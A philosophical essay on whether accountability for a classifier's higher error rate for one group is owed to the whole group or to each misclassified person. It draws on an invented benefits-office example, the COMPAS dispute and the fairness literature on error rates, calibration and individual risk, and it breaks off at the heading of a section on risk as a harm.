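# What is owed to a group, and what to a person, when a machine-learning system errs more often for that group

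## The question and the terms it needs

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. In machine learning, developers produce the sorting rule by fitting the program to many past cases rather than writing it by hand. Benefits offices, banks, hospitals and employers use classifiers to pick out claims to investigate, loans to refuse and scans that need a second look. Every classifier in practical use makes mistakes, and many make them more often about one group of people than about another. The error rate describes the group, but each mistake affects a particular person, and it is unclear whether the people behind the system have to answer to the group, to that person, or to both.

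In a short passage of *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) consider a system with a higher error rate for a population P and a specific harm to one member of P, called p. Those responsible for the system may owe an account to everyone in P, because they all faced a heightened risk, or only to p, who was harmed "because of their membership in P". Cooper and colleagues call the choice difficult and do not resolve it in the passage.

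That formulation rests on two assumptions, neither of them obvious. The first is that a heightened risk gives people grounds for complaint even when no harm results. The second is that p was harmed because p belongs to P, which is a causal claim and may be hard to prove.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A benefits office might use a classifier to find fraudulent claims. The classifier uses what the office knows about a claimant, such as income, household and earlier claims, to compute a score, which is a number for how closely the case resembles past cases of fraud. The office or its supplier must also choose a threshold, and the system flags every claim that scores above it as suspect.

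Such a system can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it flags an honest claimant, and a false negative occurs when it passes a fraudulent one. The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom the system flags or, more generally, the share of people without the feature sought whom it flags as having it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the feature whom the system misses. The denominators are easy to get wrong. If an office announces that nine in ten of its flags were correct, people still cannot tell how often the system flags honest claimants, because the figure leaves out honest claimants who were not flagged.

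If the threshold is raised, the system flags fewer honest people but misses more fraud, and lowering it does the reverse. So the number of honest people flagged depends partly on which mistakes somebody decided to tolerate. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about margins of error in general. Engineers and their employers tend to treat the margin as fixed, when it results from people's choices.

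Who suffers also depends on the kind of error. In fraud detection, a false positive hurts the claimant and a false negative costs the public money. In a system that looks for tumours, the worse error is usually a false negative, which harms the patient. So anyone reporting a differential error rate, a difference between groups in how often the system errs, has to specify which kind of error they are counting. Two groups may have the same false negative rate but very different false positive rates.

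Engineers use the term "pipeline" for the work that leads from the first idea to the flag. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, somebody formulates the task and gathers the data, and somebody chooses a type of model and a way of training it. Developers then train many versions, compare them and keep the "best" by some measure such as average accuracy. The organisation uses that version, and other people monitor it. In a benefits office, a caseworker may also review each flag before anyone acts on it. A disparity between groups can enter at any of these stages.

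### A benefits office and its two groups

In an invented case, the office runs its classifier on two groups of claimants, A and B. Each contains 10,000 people who have done nothing wrong. The classifier flags 600 of these people in group A and 200 in group B. The office stops or reclaims payments based on the flag, and each wrongly flagged person loses €3,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
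| Honest claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 600 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 6% | 2% |
| Loss per flagged person | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Total loss | €1.8 million | €0.6 million |

The pooled figures show 800 false positives among 20,000 honest people, a rate of 4%, but no group has that rate. A team that picks its model by average performance can therefore choose this one without noticing that honest people in A are falsely accused three times as often as honest people in B.

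Three numbers in group A matter for who can demand an answer. Ten thousand people had exposure, meaning that the office put them at risk of a false flag, whether or not it flagged them. They are the population for this kind of error. Claimants in group A who had committed fraud are not included, since a flag on them would be correct. Of the 10,000, about 9,400 lost nothing, and most of them probably never knew that a classifier had scored them.

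The office has a name and a file for each of the 600 misclassified people, and with enough work it could write to all of them. Each suffered a realised harm, the €3,000 they lost once the office acted on the error.

The third number is 400, the count of excess errors in group A. If the system had erred there only as often as in group B, it would have flagged 200 honest people instead of 600. The excess errors are two thirds of the group's false positives, and that share is the excess fraction. But the 400 is a difference between two counts and doesn't correspond to any list of people. Nothing in the files distinguishes claimants the system would have flagged even at the lower rate from those it would have spared. So none of the 600 can show that the disparity cost them the money, although each can say that it probably did.

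Each of the 200 people misclassified in group B lost exactly what a misclassified person in group A lost, through the same kind of error by the same system. The size of any one person's loss therefore cannot be what makes group A's grievance special.

### Two notions of accountability

The word "accountability" is important here, and people use it loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it more precisely as a relationship with two sides, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum and defend it. The forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament.

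Each element of Bovens's definition excludes something. If the benefits office puts its error rates on a website, that is transparency, which Bovens treats as only a precondition of accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what the office published. Consulting claimants before buying the system is participation rather than accountability, since an account in his sense concerns past conduct. He requires the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only handing out information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal penalties but can still be very good at getting redress for people.

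Cooper and colleagues draw four parameters from this framework that somebody has to specify before an accountability relationship can work: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The last concerns the explanation and response to challenge that the actor owes the forum. Bovens's own fourth question is instead why the actor feels compelled to give an account. In the benefits case, the candidates for "who" include the office, the firm that supplied the classifier and the official who signed the contract. "For what" might mean the 6% rate, the gap between 6% and 2%, or one wrong flag on one claimant. An office could explain one of these well and have no explanation for another.

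"To whom" also has many possible answers. Bovens observes that a public body usually faces several forums at once, each with its own criteria, and calls this the problem of many eyes. A court will ask whether the flagging was lawful, and an auditor may ask whether it saved money. An office can satisfy one forum but not another. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, illustrates this with the World Bank, which the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it and remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The benefits office might likewise give its ministry a full report every quarter on money recovered and never report anything to group A.

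An older notion starts from harm. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg set out the standard case in a 1968 paper, "Collective Responsibility", now also in Russian translation. According to Feinberg (2025), in *Коллективная ответственность*, a person ordinarily answers for a harm only when three things hold: the person caused the harm or substantially contributed to it, by act or omission; the conduct was in some way at fault; and the faulty part of the conduct led to the harm.

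Helen Nissenbaum built on Feinberg in her 1996 essay on accountability in a computerised society. As Cooper and colleagues (including Nissenbaum) recount her view, actors are accountable when they step forward to answer for harms for which they are to blame. She worried that computers would make it more common for nobody to step forward. On Lechterman's slightly broader reading of the essay, being responsible for a wrong is enough to make someone accountable for it but isn't necessary, since people sometimes also have to answer for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done. That reading suits the benefits office better, because it may well turn out that no single official there did anything blameworthy.

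The two notions give different results for group A. The blame-based notion requires a harm, so it covers the 600, but it covers the other 9,400 only if exposure to a higher risk is itself a harm or a wrong. Even for the 600, the link between fault and harm is hard to establish. If the office's fault was to tolerate a rate three times as high for group A as for group B, about 400 of them would have escaped harm without that fault, and nobody knows which 400.

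Bovens's definition, by contrast, does not mention harm. An actor may have to explain conduct that injured no one, as a ministry does when parliament reviews its budget. Under this definition, the 10,000 could call the office to account without proving a loss. But although they share a characteristic and a risk score, they are not yet a forum, because they do not meet and cannot put questions or pass judgement. Bovens doubts whether making agencies answer to clients and interest groups amounts to full accountability, because the power to judge and sanction is often missing.

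Cooper and colleagues want to join the two notions, but they don't explain why being put at risk would entitle someone to a place in the forum. Their list of who may sit there includes people who suffered harm and, in a parenthesis, people "placed in harm's way through heightened risk". It also includes representatives such as lawyers and advocacy groups, and overseers such as journalists and government agencies. A page later, they write that being harmed through blameworthy action is "(almost always) a sufficient condition" for a place in the forum, but they don't say the same about being put at risk.

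Lechterman argues that an accountability relationship needs agreement on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by what standards, and that a theory of accountability cannot supply the standards. Whether a gap between 6% and 2% is acceptable in fraud detection is a question for law and political morality, and accountability only requires somebody to address it.

### Many hands and "bugs"

Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in 1996. Two of them, "many hands" and "bugs", bear directly on the choice between P and p. The other two, blaming the computer and the software industry's ownership of its products without liability for them, matter less here.

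"Many hands" is the difficulty of finding who is to blame when many people contributed to a result. The textbook case is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a feeble response to accident reports among the causes. Perhaps none of these failings would have killed anyone without the others, and the investigators found it hard to blame a single person. Machine learning involves even more people, because developers often start from a general-purpose model that another company trained and that is itself the work of many people.

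This seems to be mainly a problem about who must answer, and Cooper and colleagues extend it to whom they must answer to, because the risk to the group and the harm to the person may arise at different stages of the pipeline. For example, the risk to the group may come from unbalanced training data and the harm to the person from implementation choices. Unless someone knows which stage caused which, nobody can tell which of the many hands should answer to P and which to p.

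That is right, but it cannot be the whole difficulty. One programmer might do everything alone, from choosing the data to setting the threshold, keep perfect records and admit it all. There would no longer be many hands, but the programmer could still ask whether to explain the matter to 10,000 people or to 600, and the records would not help. Who has a claim to hear the explanation is a moral question, and it remains even after a forum has learned from tracing who did what.

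For that question, it is often harmless to treat the office as a single actor. Bovens calls this the corporate strategy. Courts and oversight bodies hold the organisation as a whole to account for the collective outcome, without first working out which official did what. He says they can also go to whoever is at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each official by their own contribution. He considers this last, individual approach the fairest for punishment, but also the one most obstructed by the problem of many hands.

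Nissenbaum uses "bugs" to mean errors in modelling, design and coding that software makers excuse as inevitable. In 1996 the excuse was often a ploy. It is more plausible for machine learning, because a system that works from statistical patterns will get some cases wrong. Engineers are even suspicious of one that scores 100% in testing, since it has probably memorised its training data. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. When it misses a tumour, the developers can say that the specification allowed for such errors. If someone objects that this doesn't answer a particular patient, the developers can call the miss a bug, and if someone rejects that too, they can go back to the specification.

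The benefits office could likewise say that some honest claimants will always be flagged, and that its 600 happened to be the ones. That is a thin but not absurd reply to one claimant who asks why the system flagged her. It is a much worse reply to the group, because the inevitability of errors does not explain why they should be three times as frequent in A as in B. The 2% rate in B is at least some evidence that the office could have done better, but not proof, since the data on group A may be poorer in ways that nobody at the office could fix. Errors that seem inevitable can become less common when enough people refuse to accept them. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers could have dismissed unfair discrimination as one more bug, but most of them instead worked on training methods to counter it.

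### Answering and paying

Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountable parties, who answer for what they did, from liable parties, who compensate the victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an earlier version of its entry, says that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that fixating on who must pay hides the rest of what responsibility involves.

The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other. Feinberg gives clear cases in which people must pay without being at fault. Someone who blasts rock with high explosives must compensate any innocent person who gets hurt, however careful the blasting was. An employer pays for an employee's negligence even after hiring, training and supervising that employee properly. In such cases the duty to pay passes from one party to another, but he argues that guilt never does. Cooper and colleagues favour strict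 liability of this kind for a range of harms to which many people contribute, since it moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. It would do this without requiring anyone to give an explanation.

Redress here means whatever the benefits office gives to put a wrong right: correction of the record, money, an apology, an explanation or repair of the system. The office could provide only some of these. If it refunded €3,000 to each of the 600 with a form letter and no reasons, it would compensate them without accounting to anyone for the errors. If it instead explained to a parliamentary committee how the 6% came about, took the committee's criticism and lost its head of department, it would account for the errors but leave the 600 out of pocket. The forms of redress also differ in how they can be divided among people. Paying 10,000 people costs far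 more than paying 600, but an explanation costs about the same however many people hear it, and the office can hardly repair the classifier for the 600 without repairing it for everyone else in group A.

### The possible answers

The office may owe an explanation to all 10,000 honest claimants in group A. On this view, it has to explain the 6% error rate and the decisions behind it, because all of them were subject to that rate, including the 9,400 who lost nothing. Anyone who holds this view has to show either that exposure to the rate gives each claimant a complaint, or that the group has a claim of its own that does not reduce to its members' claims.

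Or the office may owe an account only to the people it misclassified. Their losses are plain, and the office can identify these people. But this answer makes the disparity almost irrelevant, because the 200 in group B have the same loss as the 600 in group A and so, it seems, the same claim. The office would owe 800 people the same account whether its errors were split 600 and 200 or 400 and 400. Someone who thinks the uneven split matters can reply that it is evidence of fault, or that people in group A lost their money for a worse reason. The second reply depends on the claim that they suffered harm because of their group membership, which nobody can show for any given person.

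The office may also owe something to both the population, for the choices that produced the error rate, and each misclassified person, for the flag and the €3,000. This view is appealing, but the 600 are among the 10,000, so the office would owe them something on both counts. Unless the view's defenders can explain what the 600 are owed as members of the group beyond what they are owed as people who lost money, the office would be answering for the same wrong twice.

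The office cannot address itself to the 400 on any of these views. The 400 may still affect how much it owes, since €1.2 million of group A's €1.8 million loss corresponds to the excess errors. The office could calculate that sum exactly without knowing which people lost the money.

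## What a group's error rate says about one member's risk

The benefits office's false positive rates, 6% in group A and 2% in group B, seem to imply that every honest person in A faced three times the risk that an honest person in B did. Group A's claim depends heavily on this inference, because most of its members have little to complain of except the risk.

But a rate of 6% can result from very different individual chances. The office might have picked 600 of the 10,000 people at random, giving each person a 6% chance of being flagged. Or 600 people might have had some feature that made a flag certain, while the other 9,400 had no chance of being flagged. Much of the debate about what a group's rate implies for its members began with a dispute over one American program.

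### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Judges in many American jurisdictions consult the scores when deciding bail, sentencing and parole. The tool does not use race as an input. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as "high risk", so a false positive was a defendant who scored at least 5 but was not arrested again in that time.

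| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| High-risk label but no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, accepted the figures but judged the tool by a different standard, positive predictive value, which is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. By the counts above, it was about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white ones, so the label was roughly as reliable for either race. Other defenders pointed to calibration, meaning that people with the same score have the same chance of rearrest whatever their race. COMPAS came close to meeting that standard too.

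Both sides had their facts right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could be, with an equation that holds for any classifier and any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the feature being predicted. If two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same positive predictive value for both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, unless its predictions are perfect. In Broward County, the base rate of rearrest was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A tool with a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both races would therefore have a false positive rate of about 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

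The base rates are open to doubt. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly affected the false positive rates, but it distorted the predictive values Northpointe relied on. More seriously, the data record arrests, not crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that American police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially a minor one. A score that predicts arrest equally well for both races may therefore overstate how likely black defendants are to commit a crime.

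*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) still reports the critics' objection that false positive rates mean little unless one considers how common reoffending is in each group. The important point for group A is that a gap in false positive rates can arise even when an office treats any two people with the same evidence against them alike.

### Rooms, class sections and people near the threshold

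Brian Hedden wanted to find out which statistical standards fairness requires. Fairness does not require a standard that a perfectly fair procedure can violate, so he looked for a procedure to which nobody could object. In Hedden (2021), *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to one of two rooms, here called east and west. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

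The east room has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. The west room has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels say, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people in the east room who get tails, and for 4 of the 10 in the west room. Yet if anyone had gone to the other room, their coin, score and prediction would have been the same. Hedden concludes that the gap in error rates does not make the algorithm unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

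The base rates are equal, so the gap arises because the west room has more people whose coins are close to even, and an algorithm makes most of its mistakes about such people. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the general effect infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, so it changes with the group's distribution of risk even if the threshold stays the same. To make the rates equal, an office often has to treat some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of another as low-risk.

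The same thing could have happened in the benefits office. Suppose the classifier relies on how irregular a claimant's earnings are. In both groups, it wrongly flags 11% of honest people with irregular earnings and 1% of those with steady earnings. Half of the honest claimants in group A have irregular earnings, compared with a tenth in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 5,000 people, 550 flagged | 1,000 people, 110 flagged |
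| Steady earnings | 5,000 people, 50 flagged | 9,000 people, 90 flagged |
| All honest claimants | 10,000 people, 600 flagged | 10,000 people, 200 flagged |

These are exactly the rates of 6% and 2%. But no claimant in A had a higher risk than a claimant in B with the same kind of earnings, and the steady earners in A had a lower risk than the average claimant in B.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, turned the point into an explicit argument about complaints. A teacher grades the papers of two class sections by the same rubric. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. In each section, one in five of the Bs the teacher gives should have been an A. So 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, a rate of 10%, while in section 2, 4 of the 10 do, a rate of 40%. Filbert, one of those four, complains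 that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

Long thinks that Filbert may complain about the mistake but not about the gap. His argument has three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate in their own group gives people no reason to wish they had belonged to the other group.
2. People with no reason to wish this have no complaint about the procedure that rests on the gap.
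3. If no member has such a complaint, the gap is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which Long defends by saying that Filbert's risk was 20% in either section. This is a mistake, or at least a change of subject, because the 20% is the chance that a paper with a B deserved an A. Filbert is asking about the chance that a paper deserving an A would get a B, which is what a false positive rate measures. Northpointe and ProPublica had similarly argued about different quantities.

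A better defence of the premise is that the teacher would have given the same paper the same grade by the same rubric, whichever section Filbert was in. But this works only if the section had no effect on the paper. If section 2 had a bad tutor, Filbert might have written a clearer paper in section 1 and got his A, which would give him good reason to wish he had been there.

Long also argues against equalising false positive rates by imagining a government that gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest, to help them stay out of trouble. A false positive would then be a windfall, and equalising the rates would mean setting a higher bar for black defendants and giving the money to fewer of them. Long grants that false positive rates can still matter indirectly. A neighbourhood may suffer badly when the courts needlessly detain a large share of its residents, and people may draw harmful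 conclusions from the rate itself.

Hedden concludes from his coin example only that fairness does not always require equal error rates. The rooms in the example have no history of oppression and do not shape the people in them, whereas race and gender affect both how people behave and what an algorithm can observe about them. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics accept his limited claim but argue that his reasoning does not carry over to most automated decision systems now in use, and that equal error rates may even be necessary for some of them. They seem right to resist extending his reasoning, because an example in which group membership has no effect on a person cannot settle cases in which it has a large one.

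### Equal rates with unequal risks

Two groups can also have equal error rates when their members face unequal risks. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a jury that is readier to convict black defendants than white ones on the same evidence. Prosecutors charge white people only when the evidence is strong, but charge black people even when it is weak. Many black defendants are therefore clearly innocent, and the jury acquits most of them. These acquittals lower the false conviction rate among black defendants and can cancel out the effect of the jury's bias on that rate.

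An auditor who compares only false positive rates can miss unequal treatment. Suppose a jury convicts 10 of 100 innocent white defendants, all of whom face strong evidence. Of 100 innocent black defendants, 20 face strong evidence and the jury convicts 6 of them, while 80 face weak evidence and it convicts 4. The false positive rate is 10% for both races, but an innocent black defendant facing strong evidence has a 30% chance of conviction, three times that of an innocent white defendant facing the same evidence.

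Switching to calibration would not help either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood and deliberately ignores their income and credit history. If black and white applicants within each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank can still use the scores to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky neighbourhoods.

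Calibration can also fail where bias seems absent. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, by Lippert-Rasmussen, describes a case in which 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. Its error rates are therefore equal for men and women, but 84% of the men it deems qualified actually are, compared with 27% of the women. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that the men have a complaint about this. If they have none, fairness does not always require calibration either. He is open in principle to adjusting scores to equalize false positive rates.

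### From rates to risks

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a replacement for equal error rates, which describe groups rather than the risk each person bears. Only someone who bears a greater risk than others can complain of it. The proposed test is therefore whether innocent people run the same risk of being wrongly classified whatever their race, sex or religion.

This needs a notion of risk that is distinct from the group's error rate. The paper defines the risk of false conviction as the probability that a person would be convicted if innocent, judged by the best information reasonably available to those who design the system. It compares a trial to the toss of a weighted coin. The real process may be fully determined, but the designers do not know all its details, so the coin represents what they do know. If all innocent defendants get the same coin, their risks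 are equal. The biased jury uses a coin weighted more towards "convict" for black defendants, which shows why they have a complaint even though the error rates are equal. In Hedden's rooms and Long's sections, by contrast, each person would get the same coin whichever room or section they were in.

It is hard for the designers to decide how much about a person to hold fixed when comparing risks. In one of the paper's cases, an algorithm predicts crime from age, and Muslims in a certain country tend to be younger than Christians because most immigrants there are Muslim and immigrants tend to be young. A Muslim and a Christian of the same age run the same risk of a false label, and comparing people of the same age seems right in this case. In another case, an algorithm predicts crime from income, and employers discriminate against a minority in hiring. People with the same income again run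 equal risks, but this comparison seems to miss that a member of the minority might well have earned more, and escaped the false label, if employers had not discriminated.

The paper's answer is to look at causation. Religion does not affect a person's age, so age is held fixed when comparing people of different religions. Minority status does affect income, so income must be allowed to vary with it. The resulting principle, causal equal protection, is that nobody should face a greater risk of being misclassified because of a protected characteristic. It applies even when the causal path is innocent. Suppose a group's members earned less only because they cared less about careers. An algorithm that treated low income as a sign of crime would still put them at greater risk, and they would still have a complaint.

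In the benefits office example, the principle supports a narrower conclusion than the population's claim requires. Suppose that the groups are otherwise alike, and that discrimination by employers explains the whole difference in earnings and never improved anyone's earnings. Without it, 4,000 of the 5,000 irregular earners in A would have had steady earnings, and the average risk of these 5,000 people would have been 3% instead of 11%. The 5,000 people in A who already had steady earnings would have run a 1% risk either way. Membership therefore raises the risk from 2% to 6% for a person in A whose earnings are unknown, but doesn't raise it for someone known to have steady earnings, as half the group does.

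So "each member ran a higher risk" is true only when some facts about each member are unknown. Perhaps it is right to judge a policy in advance without those facts. It is harder to see why a steady earner should rely on the claim afterwards, when the office can use her file to tell her that her risk was 1%.

A designer might also object that this is a complaint about employers. The paper raises this objection and answers, reasonably, that people who build algorithms should not be oblivious to the society in which others will use them. That gives the designer a reason to act, but it doesn't establish how much of the blame is the designer's.

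An honest person's risk of being flagged also depends on the kind of evidence the algorithm uses. Irregular earnings are predictive evidence, meaning that they may lead a person to cheat but do not result from cheating. An honest claimant with irregular earnings is therefore as likely to be flagged as a dishonest one. A wage slip from an undeclared job is diagnostic evidence, because it results from the conduct in question. An algorithm that relied on diagnostic evidence would rarely flag honest people, even if discrimination had made fraud more common in group A.

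Diagnostic evidence can mislead too. In the paper's example, people of one race live in more violent neighbourhoods and so own guns more often. This makes a search more likely to find a bullet matching the one at a crime scene, even when the defendant is innocent. A court could correct for this by giving the match less weight for such defendants. Causal equal protection permits using race in this way to equalise the risks.

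The most serious objection is to the idea of changing a person's race and tracing the effects. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti argue in *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) that race is too entangled with where people live, study and work to be changed while everything else stays the same. They prefer to ask whether a piece of evidence would still indicate what it does now in a similar world without the relevant injustice.

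Loi and colleagues' main example compares sending out police patrols based on historical crime data with sending them based on cameras spread evenly over the city. Both methods send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, and race influences both through the history that concentrated crime there. But cameras would record crimes in a just society too, whereas past crime would often predict future crime poorly in a city that had never segregated its residents. Loi and colleagues do not reject evidence that fails their test. They ask for more caution when it is used to punish, and see additional reason to use it for support. They think COMPAS largely fails the test because factors such as prior arrests and employment reflect structural disadvantage.

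Irregular earnings might well pass this test, if they make it easier to misreport income in any society. The irregular earners in A would then have a complaint under causal equal protection but not under the newer test. The disagreement is partly over whether the objection is to the extra risk, wherever it came from, as under causal equal protection, or to evidence that owes its value to injustice, as Loi and colleagues argue.

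### Worse performance for the worse-off

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone think a disparity can be criticized without appealing to individual risks. In Lazar and Stone (2023), *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, a model is unjust if its developers could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. The fault is in the predictions themselves, whatever decisions people base on them. People have generally built tools and statistics, from sensors to the census, around the better-off. These work better for the better-off as a result, which helps keep the disadvantage in place. Developers therefore have reason to make up for past neglect and to avoid adding to it.

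Suppose group A is disadvantaged, and a different model would lower group A's false positive rate from 6% to 3% while raising group B's from 2% to 2.5%. On this view, the office's current model is probably unjust, and we can conclude this without working out which claimants ran a greater risk.

Lazar and Stone answer Hedden that an innocent statistical artefact explains the whole gap between his rooms, that nothing is at stake, and that the people in neither room have suffered any injustice. If the same people played repeatedly for money, the arrangement would begin to look less fair, and more so against a background of injustice. Lazar and Stone allow that infra-marginality makes a disparity less serious, because only avoidable underperformance counts. A bad cause makes it more serious, as when exam-monitoring software works worse for darker skin partly because lighter skin is the default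 for cameras. The power of whoever adopts the model also matters, so a state bears more responsibility than a private individual.

Loi and colleagues agree that background injustice matters but point out that the principle cannot distinguish the two policing systems, since both operate in the same unjust society. The principle is also limited in the benefits case because it compares how well a model works for groups. It can show that the office should have used a different model, but not that any particular claimant in A ran a greater risk or that each of the 10,000 has a complaint of their own. It supports the population's claim only if a group can have a claim that does not depend on what each member suffered.

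### One claimant and several risks

Half of the honest claimants in group A are women. If the classifier wrongly flagged 450 of the 5,000 women and 150 of the 5,000 men, the false positive rate is 9% for the women and 3% for the men, and the group's 6% average describes neither. The men are much closer to group B's 2% than to the women in their own group, and an office that compared only A with B would miss this difference. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, gives this as a standard objection to group measures, which can look satisfactory for race and for sex separately while black women, for example, fare badly. One can check smaller groups, but there are soon too many combinations to test.

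These figures fit the earlier ones about earnings. If 4,000 of the women in A and 1,000 of the men have irregular earnings, flagging 11% of irregular earners and 1% of steady earners produces the 450 and the 150. Suppose an honest woman in group A has steady earnings. The office could describe her risk in at least four ways.

| Class of honest claimants | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone in both groups | 4% |
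| Group A | 6% |
| Women in group A | 9% |
| Steady earners | 1% |

She belongs to all four classes, and every rate in the table is correct. This is the reference class problem. The probability we assign to a person depends on which class we put them in, and the facts about that person do not determine which class is the right one.

The narrowest class is too narrow, because with enough detail it contains only her. A classifier generally gives the same output for the same data, so her risk would be either zero or 100%. It would be 100% for each of the 600 and zero for each of the 9,400. Nobody could then say that a misclassified person had merely been unlucky.

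Binns similarly argues that measures meant to treat people as individuals are a special case of fairness to groups, because a model that gives similar outputs to similar people still generalises from others who share their features. A score also cannot be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate, according to an argument by Lily Hu reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. A score of 8 may indicate the same risk for black and white defendants but different risks for young and old ones.

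*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* narrows the choice by defining risk in terms of what the designers could reasonably know. They knew that their classifier used earnings, so they could have put this woman's risk at 1%. A journalist who knew only that she was an honest claimant in group A would have said 6%, without being mistaken. Still, if the office must answer for what it imposed on her, its own information seems more relevant than the journalist's. Otherwise an office could change the risks it answers for just by publishing its figures under different headings.

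### When a gap supports one person's complaint

Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness, since the gap may have come from a biased score or from different thresholds for the two groups. The strength of that evidence depends on what else is known about the groups. A claimant in group A therefore needs more evidence than the gap to complain on her own behalf.

The difference in error rates first has to be more than luck. A difference between 6% and 2% can't be luck when each group has 10,000 honest people. But if the office had wrongly flagged 3 of 50 honest people in one group and 1 of 50 in the other, the rates would still be 6% and 2%, and they would prove very little.

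Her membership must also have raised her own chance of a false flag. The clearest case is when group A has a lower threshold, or when the same score means something different for its members. In an example of Long's, 80% of white defendants with a score of 8 are rearrested, but only 60% of black defendants with that score. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 then needlessly detains 40% of the black defendants at that score and 20% of the white ones. Even here, someone whose score was far from the threshold ran no extra risk. If membership raised the risk by affecting earnings, causal equal protection gives a complaint to the irregular earners whose work was less secure because of their membership. If the groups merely happen to differ in earnings, as the religious groups did in age, membership raised nobody's risk.

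The comparison must use an error that harms the person affected. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistics have at best a vague connection to what happens to people. If caseworkers threw out most of the wrong flags in group A and hardly any in group B, the gap in wrong flags would overstate the gap in the risk of losing €3,000, and group B could even face the higher risk.

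Some complaints do not depend on a difference in error rates between the groups. Long accepts that people may object if a tool exposes them to more risk than necessary because it is too inaccurate, and a claimant in either group A or group B could make this objection.

A claimant in A can check little of this herself. She would need to know the thresholds, how reliable the scores are in each group, and how the wrong flags are distributed by earnings and sex. The office has that information or could work it out, and the two published rates give her good reason to ask for it. The reply will determine whether she also has a complaint about her own risk.

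## Whether exposure to a higher risk of error is itself a wrong

The 9,400 honest claimants in group A whom the classifier cleared kept their money and probably never heard of the classifier. If they have any complaint against the benefits office, it has to be about the risk of error, because nothing else happened to them.

Philosophers call a risk pure when it does not lead to the harm it threatens and the person exposed to it is unaware of it. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives the example of Beth, who drinks too much, drives home and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, but it is harder to say what the wrong consists in, since his evening goes exactly as it would have if she had taken a taxi.

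Some philosophers say that the risk itself harms Adam, and others say that Beth wrongs him without harming him. Someone who rejects both answers may say that risks matter only through their effects, such as fear, precautions and abandoned plans. On that view, Adam would have no complaint of his own, however badly Beth behaved, because the risk had none of these effects on him.

The answer affects what the office might have to pay. Tort law, under which people claim compensation for private wrongs, ordinarily requires a loss or harm. Rowe notes that many more acts would require compensation if a risk of harm counted as harm.

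### Risk as a harm

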